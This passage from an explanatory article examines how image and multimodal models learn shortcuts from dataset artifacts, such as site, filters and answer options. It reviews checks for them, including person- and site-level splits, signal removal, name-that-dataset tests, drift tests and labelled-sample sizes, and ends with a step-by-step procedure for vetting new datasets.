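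Selecting patients to skew one attribute also changes others. To avoid this, the researchers kept the same X-rays and smoothed each with one of two filters, depending on the diagnosis. They made three versions, in which the filters were easy, moderately hard or difficult to tell apart. Networks trained to identify the filter had AUCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.73, respectively.

All three versions of the filter matched the diagnosis perfectly, so they were equally predictive and differed only in availability. The easy and moderate filters made the heart-failure model significantly worse on images where filter and diagnosis were unrelated, but the difficult filter did not. This result on real medical images supports Hermann and colleagues' account, although the Michigan test set was small.

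### When damaged training images help

Artifacts in training data can also improve a model. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) added random noise, black and white specks, or blur, each at three strengths, to training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and planes. They varied the share of damaged images from 0% to 100% and trained ten networks for every setting.

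Networks trained only on clean images did badly on test sets in which every image was damaged. Damaging 5% to 10% of the training images brought most of the improvement, and damaging more added little. Mild damage to the training images had little effect on the score for clean images, but strong damage lowered it, especially when much of the training set was damaged.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues chose the images to damage at random, so damage was about equally common in every class. In the gradient example, this balance affects the first training step. Suppose half the images are positives and half negatives, and a feature has the value 5 on the 10% of images that are damaged and 0 on the others. If all the damaged images are positives, E[*y* *x*] for that feature is 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. If half are positives and half negatives, it is 5 × (0.05 − 0.05) = 0, and the first training step does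 not change the feature's weight.

The network then can't lower its loss just by detecting damage. To classify the damaged images, it has to learn features of the object that survive the damage. Similarly, mixing the classes during recording keeps a network from lowering its loss just by detecting drift in gas-sensor or EEG data.

So the same artifact can do harm or good, depending mainly on whether it is equally common in every class (in the notation of the first section, whether P(*a* | *y*) is the same for every *y*). For it to help, some of the real signal must also survive the damage, and the training images must resemble production data. These networks were trained and tested on the same kinds of damage, so the results don't show that blurred training images would prepare a network for, say, a folded tissue section.

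Balancing an artifact across classes doesn't guarantee equal performance for every group. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a network can do worse on a group whose examples are more complex for it, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut.

### Whether more data or pretraining solves the problem

Collecting more examples in the same way leaves E[*y* *x*] unchanged, so the artifact keeps its early advantage in training. More data can still help if it includes exceptions to the artifact. In Puli and colleagues' task, a larger training set with the same number of features contains more exceptions, and the model eventually has too few noise features to memorise them all. But if every positive comes from one source and every negative from another, a million more examples collected that way won't include any exceptions. A few hundred examples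 that break the pattern would be more informative.

Pretraining doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts. Rane and colleagues' skin-lesion networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but still learned to use the lens. Jabbour and colleagues' skewed models also started from ImageNet weights and still learned a shortcut. Hermann and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained networks relied on the background.

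How developers train a network after pretraining can affect how much it relies on a shortcut. Jabbour and colleagues pretrained a network on the two public X-ray collections, then trained it to detect pneumonia in Michigan patients, among whom pneumonia was not correlated with age. They then trained only the last layer on heart-failure data skewed by age. The AUC on balanced test data was 0.84, compared with 0.66 when they started from ImageNet and retrained every layer on the skewed data.

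Freezing helps because training on the skewed data can no longer create new features for detecting the artifact and can only reweight existing ones in the last layer. When the researchers made pneumonia strongly correlated with the smoothing filter as well, most of the benefit disappeared for the easy and moderate filters, because the frozen layers had already learned to detect them.

A developer who can't choose the pretraining data could try to remove the artifact from a frozen encoder's output. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, tested this on three general image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. If *h* is the encoder's output and *v* is a direction of length 1 that corresponds to the artifact, the corrected output is

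*h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*.

This removes everything along *v*, including any useful information. A linear support vector machine was especially good at finding a direction that separated images with the unwanted feature from images without it, but removing that direction still changed the classifier's performance on images that had never contained the feature.

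## Which checks reveal the mismatch, and what each one misses

Training alone won't keep a network from learning artifacts, so developers have to look for them. The table lists the main checks in an order a team could follow.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from site, date or file properties | Records of how each example was made | Recorded artifacts that go with the label | It misses anything nobody recorded |
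| Split by person, site or recording block | Several groups, each with every class | Scores that depend on recognising a group | A link between site and label survives a split by person |
| Remove the signal | A way to hide all of it | Label information in the rest of the input | Some signal may remain, or a model may refuse to answer |
| Predict something the input can't show | An unrelated label for the same examples | Confounders that a network can exploit | The label may be related after all |
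| Identify the dataset | Examples from two or more sources | Any visible difference between sources | The difference may be harmless |
| Match the classes, edit inputs or audit concepts | A list of suspected artifacts | Reliance on an artifact from the list | It misses artifacts that aren't on the list |
| External test | Labelled examples collected separately | Lower performance on new data | Both collections may share an artifact |
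| Compare incoming data with training data | Unlabelled production data | Changes in the inputs | Many changes are harmless, and some harmful ones are invisible |
| Label a random sample during use | Expert labels | Actual errors | A small sample can miss a large drop |

### Counting by site and splitting by person

The first check needs only the dataset's metadata. The team counts how many examples of each class came from each site, machine and period, then trains a simple model to predict the label from that metadata. A classifier that used only file properties exposed the fault in the children's chest X-rays.

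The team then has to choose how to split the data into training and test sets, and every later score depends on that choice. For example, a brain scan consists of many slices. If slices from the same brain end up in both sets, a network can recognise the brain instead of the disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) cites an analysis in which splitting by slice inflated accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Accuracy was about 67% when the network was tested only on people absent from the training set. Of the 264 studies in the review, 46 gave only the number of recordings or images, so readers can't tell how many people took part.

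Testing a model on people excluded from its training data isn't always enough to establish that it generalizes. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 133 people who had walked across a pressure-sensitive walkway at one of three sites.

| Site | People with Parkinson's disease | Controls |
|---|---|---|
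| JHOC | 49 | 0 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 |

They trained logistic regression models and never put the same person in both the training and test parts. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Information used | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Site only | All sites together | 0.955 |
| 159 gait measurements | All sites together | 0.882 |
| Site, age, sex and gait | All sites together | 0.950 |
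| 159 gait measurements | Within Seattle | 0.668 (0.477–0.836) |
| 159 gait measurements | Trained on the other two sites, tested on Seattle | 0.576 (0.375–0.770) |

The score for site alone follows almost directly from the counts. There are 65 × 68 = 4,420 pairs of a patient and a control, and in only 16 × 19 = 304 of them do both people come from Seattle. A rule that ranks JHOC above Seattle and Seattle above Bayview gets the other 4,116 pairs right and ties on the 304, so its AUC is

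(4,116 + 304/2) / 4,420 = 0.966.

Splitting by person barely lowers this, because the training and test parts contain the same link between site and diagnosis.

Adding gait to site, age and sex did not raise the AUC, but that comparison was unlikely to detect an effect. Once a model includes site, gait can improve only the ranking of the 304 Seattle pairs, about 7% of the total. If gait ranked those pairs as well as it did in the Seattle-only test, the overall AUC would rise by about 0.01.

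The Seattle-only test is the fairest of the five, but it includes just 35 people, and its interval stretches from chance to a useful score. The walkway recordings may well contain signs of Parkinson's disease, but this collection isn't enough to establish that. The sites used the same equipment models and protocol, so differences between the participants may explain much of the difference between sites. The Bayview controls averaged 79 years old, and the JHOC patients averaged 66.

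Pooled scores can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues trained a network on breast X-rays from a US hospital and a UK collection. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US screening exams and 31.4% of the UK ones. They then trained a second network with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both sources.

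| Training | AUC, US | AUC, UK | AUC, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Balanced between sources | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |

The balanced network was better at each site, but its pooled score was lower. A team that compared only pooled scores would have kept the worse network.

Tsue and colleagues also built two lopsided test sets. One combined UK cancers with US non-cancers, so recognising the source helped the network, while the other combined US cancers with UK non-cancers, so doing so hurt it. The gap in AUC between these sets shrank from 0.367 to 0.092 after balancing. The gap directly measures how much a network depends on the source, but calculating it requires both classes from every source.

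### Removing the signal

If a network can still predict the label when the thing it should detect is missing, something else in the input carries information about the label.

In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) cut 20 × 20 pixel squares from the four corners and the centre of each image in thirteen widely used cancer datasets. They then trained four common networks on the squares from each position. Accuracy was as high as 93%.

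The experiments treat the squares as free of medical information, which is doubtful for some of them. The centre of a skin photograph often shows the lesion, and tissue can extend into the corners of a microscope image. The accuracies also need to be compared with a suitable baseline. In BreakHis, one of the breast-tissue datasets, 69% of the images at 100× magnification show cancer, so a model that always answers "cancer" is right 69% of the time. Its 7,909 images come from only 82 patients, so the colour of a small square could identify a patient if the same patient's images appear in both the training and test sets. The results are a good reason to inspect these datasets, but they don't show how much of a normal network's score comes from artifacts.

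In the mammography study, Tsue and colleagues erased the breast tissue and kept only the view markers, the labels on an X-ray that identify the breast and the angle. A network trained on these images had an AUC of 0.691 at the US hospital, where cancer was about twice as common in images without markers. At the UK sites its AUC was 0.542, so a team testing only there would have seen little sign of a problem. The researchers removed everything outside the breast before training their other networks.

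Hiding part of an image can't expose every shortcut. *Mask of Truth* reports that this kind of test gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. A network may use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye, and hiding regions can't detect that.

### Medical questions without the image

Researchers can run the test on a multimodal model, which accepts both text and images, by leaving out the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

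| Questions | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

The first two rows don't prove that anything is wrong, because the questions describe the patient and a doctor would use that description too. The third row is more worrying. Clinicians had agreed that these questions required the image, so accuracy without it should be close to chance, which is 20%.

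To find the source of the clues, the researchers replaced the wrong answer options with options from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so the clues were in the original set of options. Certain options may often appear with certain answers, or the model may have used the set to recognise a question from its training data.

The result also depends on how often a model refuses to answer. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused. Anyone who tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that the questions contained no clues.

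Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks of images and video. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract the accuracy that guessing would achieve. On the 175 NEJM questions, for instance, GPT-5 kept 37.7/66.3 = 57% of its accuracy, but only

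(37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) = 38%

of its advantage over chance.

The result of testing a model without the image also depends on the prompt's wording. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left out the image without comment. Developers often use the prompt that asks for a guess to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some of those questions.

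Training a model on the text alone is a more demanding check. Researchers took a language model that can't process images and trained it on the questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. It beat every leading multimodal model on the held-out test questions, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The training and test questions must share patterns that reveal many of the answers.

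Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training may not correct this. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The lowest average loss that a model can reach is H(*A* | *Q*) if it ignores the image and H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) if it uses it, where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Ignoring the image therefore costs

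H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

which is the information that the image adds to the question. If the text nearly determines the answer, the cost is close to zero.

Across the study's ten kinds of image, from chest X-rays to documents, seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, although using five models also gives five chances to guess right.

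The study used three controls: a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. Wrong images of the same kind are the hardest to reject because the model has to check the details, not just the type of picture. Before extra training, the models treated a black or wrong image as valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. Training them to decline such questions reduced this to between 3% and 18%, and most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind. But the training also made the models sometimes decline when the image was correct. In four training runs of one model, this happened for 3.5% to 25% of the valid images.

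### Predicting the impossible

Another control keeps the input intact but replaces the label with one that the input shouldn't reveal. If a network can predict that label, its success on the real task is weaker evidence that it learned the task. The classifier that named a gas before its release failed such a test, as did the networks that predicted false block labels from brain recordings.

In 2024, Hill, Schilling and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people ate refried beans or drank beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. ZME Science reports that they identified the clinic with 98.2% accuracy and the patient's sex with 98.7%.

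If men and women in the study drank different amounts of beer, a network could predict beer drinking from real sex differences in the bones shown in knee images. The AUC of 0.73 may therefore combine the effects of anatomy, clinic and machine. The false block labels were a stricter control because nothing in the images could predict them.

If a network in this experiment could reach an AUC of 0.73 for beer, then an AUC of 0.75 for a disease in the same collection is little evidence that a network has detected the disease. Removing one confounder may not help much, because when the researchers prevented a network from using one of these cues, it learned another. They also caution that a network may be able to learn a cue without using it for another task.

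### Naming the dataset

In a name-that-dataset test, researchers mix images from several collections and train a classifier to identify the source of each one. If the collections were random samples of the same population, the classifier could do no better than chance. Torralba and Efros introduced the test with 12 image datasets, and a simple classifier did much better than chance.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, re-examined Liu and He's newer version of the test, which uses three huge collections of web images. Random guesses about which collection an image came from would be right 33.3% of the time. Liu and He's network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for 20 human experts. A network with only 7,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 72.4%. Such a small network is unlikely to recognize the content of photographs better than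 people do.

Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of the networks' success at naming an image's dataset to resolution. The datasets hold images of different original sizes, and developers resize them all to one size before training. The resizing leaves fine patterns that depend on the original size. Networks could still name the dataset when the researchers used computer-generated images with no meaningful content.

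Another proposed test checks for differences in content. The encoder DINOv2 gives each image an embedding that mostly reflects what the image shows, and an algorithm groups the images by their embeddings without using their sources. The groups matched the datasets barely better than chance. The datasets may still differ in content, because the algorithm finds the largest differences between images first. It may separate dogs from beaches even if one dataset has many more dogs than another.

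For a developer worried about shortcuts, a difference in resolution between sources matters as much as a difference in content. Either can become a shortcut if the source also predicts the label, as it did in the COVID-19 X-ray datasets. It helps to test whether the data predict the source separately within each class. Sifat and colleagues did this and found that gait predicted the site even among people with the same diagnosis, so differences in diagnosis can't explain the result.

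A team that suspects a particular artifact can balance it across the classes, edit it in the input, or estimate its influence on the output with a concept audit such as ICON. The *SHORTKIT-ML* toolkit combines several tests for shortcuts in the embeddings of medical images.

### How often researchers run external tests

Most published models have no external test. Pinto Neto and Pinho found that 20 of 264 studies of Parkinson's disease (7.6%) had one, although the median accuracy was 95.3%. They selected the most cited studies of each type of data, so the share in the whole field may differ.

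Only ten of the 20 studies gave internal and external scores that readers can compare. Performance fell in eight and rose in two:

- Accuracy changed by between −29.0 and +1.8 percentage points in six studies.
- AUC fell in all three studies that reported it. For example, a blood-based model fell from 0.83 to 0.72 and a voice model from 0.98 to 0.78.
- Balanced accuracy fell in the remaining study from about 82% to between 38% and 65%.

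Researchers may be more willing to publish an external score when it is good, so we can't estimate the typical loss from these ten studies. Even the two increases deserve some caution. One EEG model's score rose from 99.7% to 99.9%, but an artifact shared by both collections can also produce scores that high.

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found external tests in 40 of 213 studies (18.8%). Most of these tests used another public benchmark, such as a different edition of the same annual challenge, and few used patients from independent hospitals. Different editions of a challenge can share hospitals, image preparation and even patients.

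Among studies that outlined tumours, those with an external test had a mean Dice score of 0.905, compared with 0.887 for those without. The difference is not statistically significant. The two groups also used different models and different data, so the comparison isn't evidence that models keep their accuracy elsewhere. To measure that, researchers have to score the same model on both internal and external data. Brak and colleagues found no study that reported, in a form they could extract, how much performance fell with added noise, lower resolution or a change of scanner.

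### Comparing incoming data with training data

After release, a team usually has plenty of inputs but few labels. Drift tests use the inputs alone. One of the simplest, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, takes a single quantity, such as brightness or the model's score, and measures the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in two samples:

*D* = max |*F*_training(*x*) − *F*_production(*x*)|,

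where *F*(*x*) is the share of examples with a value of at most *x*. To compare whole images, a team can run a name-that-dataset test with the training data and the incoming data as the two datasets.

Large samples make drift tests very sensitive. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. With *n* examples in each sample, that gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36√(2/*n*), which is 0.19 for 100 examples and 0.006 for 100,000. A busy hospital would therefore get alarms for changes far too small to affect a diagnosis, so it is better to set a limit on the size of the gap than to rely on significance.

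A drift test can also miss a serious failure. In the worked example from the first section, half of the training images contained the artifact. When the artifact became unrelated to the label, the share of images containing it and the share the model flagged both stayed at half, but the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

A test on whole images might detect that the artifact now appears alongside different things, such as a ruler next to a harmless mole. But it couldn't measure how many diagnoses were wrong, because that requires labels.

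### How many labelled positives a team needs

Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 90% when it was released, and a team wants to know whether this has fallen to 80%. Only labelled positives help, because negatives don't affect sensitivity. If the team treats the original sensitivity *p*₀ as known and wants to detect a fall to *p*₁, the usual approximation for the number of positives is

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

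The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With *p*₀ = 0.9 and *p*₁ = 0.8,

*n* = (0.588 + 0.336)² / 0.01 ≈ 86.

Among 86 positive patients, the model would find about 77 if its sensitivity were still 90% and about 69 if it had fallen to 80%, so deciding whether sensitivity has fallen depends on a difference of eight or nine patients.

If the original 90% is an estimate from a sample, or if the team wants to compare two periods, the team needs 199 positives in each sample or period. The table gives the numbers for other drops from 90%. Its last column assumes that 2% of people have the disease and that the team chooses people to label at random.

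| Sensitivity falls to | Positives needed, original value known | Positives needed in each of two samples | People to label, original value known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 686 | 15,800 |
| 80% | 86 | 199 | 4,300 |
| 70% | 24 | 62 | 1,200 |

If a team wants to detect a drop in performance half as large, it needs roughly four times as many cases. The US test set in the mammography study had 102 cancers in 11,593 screening exams. At that rate, finding 86 cancers would take about 9,800 exams, and finding 199 would take about 22,600. The Indian eye-screening audit found about eight severe cases a quarter, so collecting 86 would take more than two and a half years.

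Labels can also arrive late. Tsue and colleagues counted an exam as a cancer if a biopsy confirmed one within 12 months, and generally required two years of follow-up before counting an exam as cancer-free. A hospital that used the same rules might not learn until much later that its model had begun to miss tumours.

Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that runs an independent test every month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The team can label fewer patients by sampling more heavily from those with high scores and weighting the results to correct for this. But each missed case among the low scores then counts for many patients, so a few such cases can change the estimate substantially.

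Drift tests and labelled samples work best together. A drift test can flag a new camera within a day, and the team can then label extra images from that camera without waiting for the next routine sample.

### A sequence for a new dataset

1. Count the examples of each class by site, machine, date and file type. If a source has only one class, collect the other class there before training anything.
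2. Hold out whole people. Where the data allow it, hold out whole recording blocks and sites too, and report the score within each site beside the pooled one.
3. Train simple models on the site, date, file properties, age and sex, using the same split. If the network does no better than these, its score is not evidence that it detects the disease.
4. Hide the signal and train the network again on what remains. If it still beats chance, find out why, and repeat the test after each correction, because another artifact may take the place of the first.
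5. Fix the model and its threshold, then test both on a site that had no part in development. Each class there should come from the same machines and the same kind of patient.
6. Run the model on live data without acting on its results. Label a random sample with enough positives to detect the smallest fall in sensitivity that would harm patients, and keep sampling after release.
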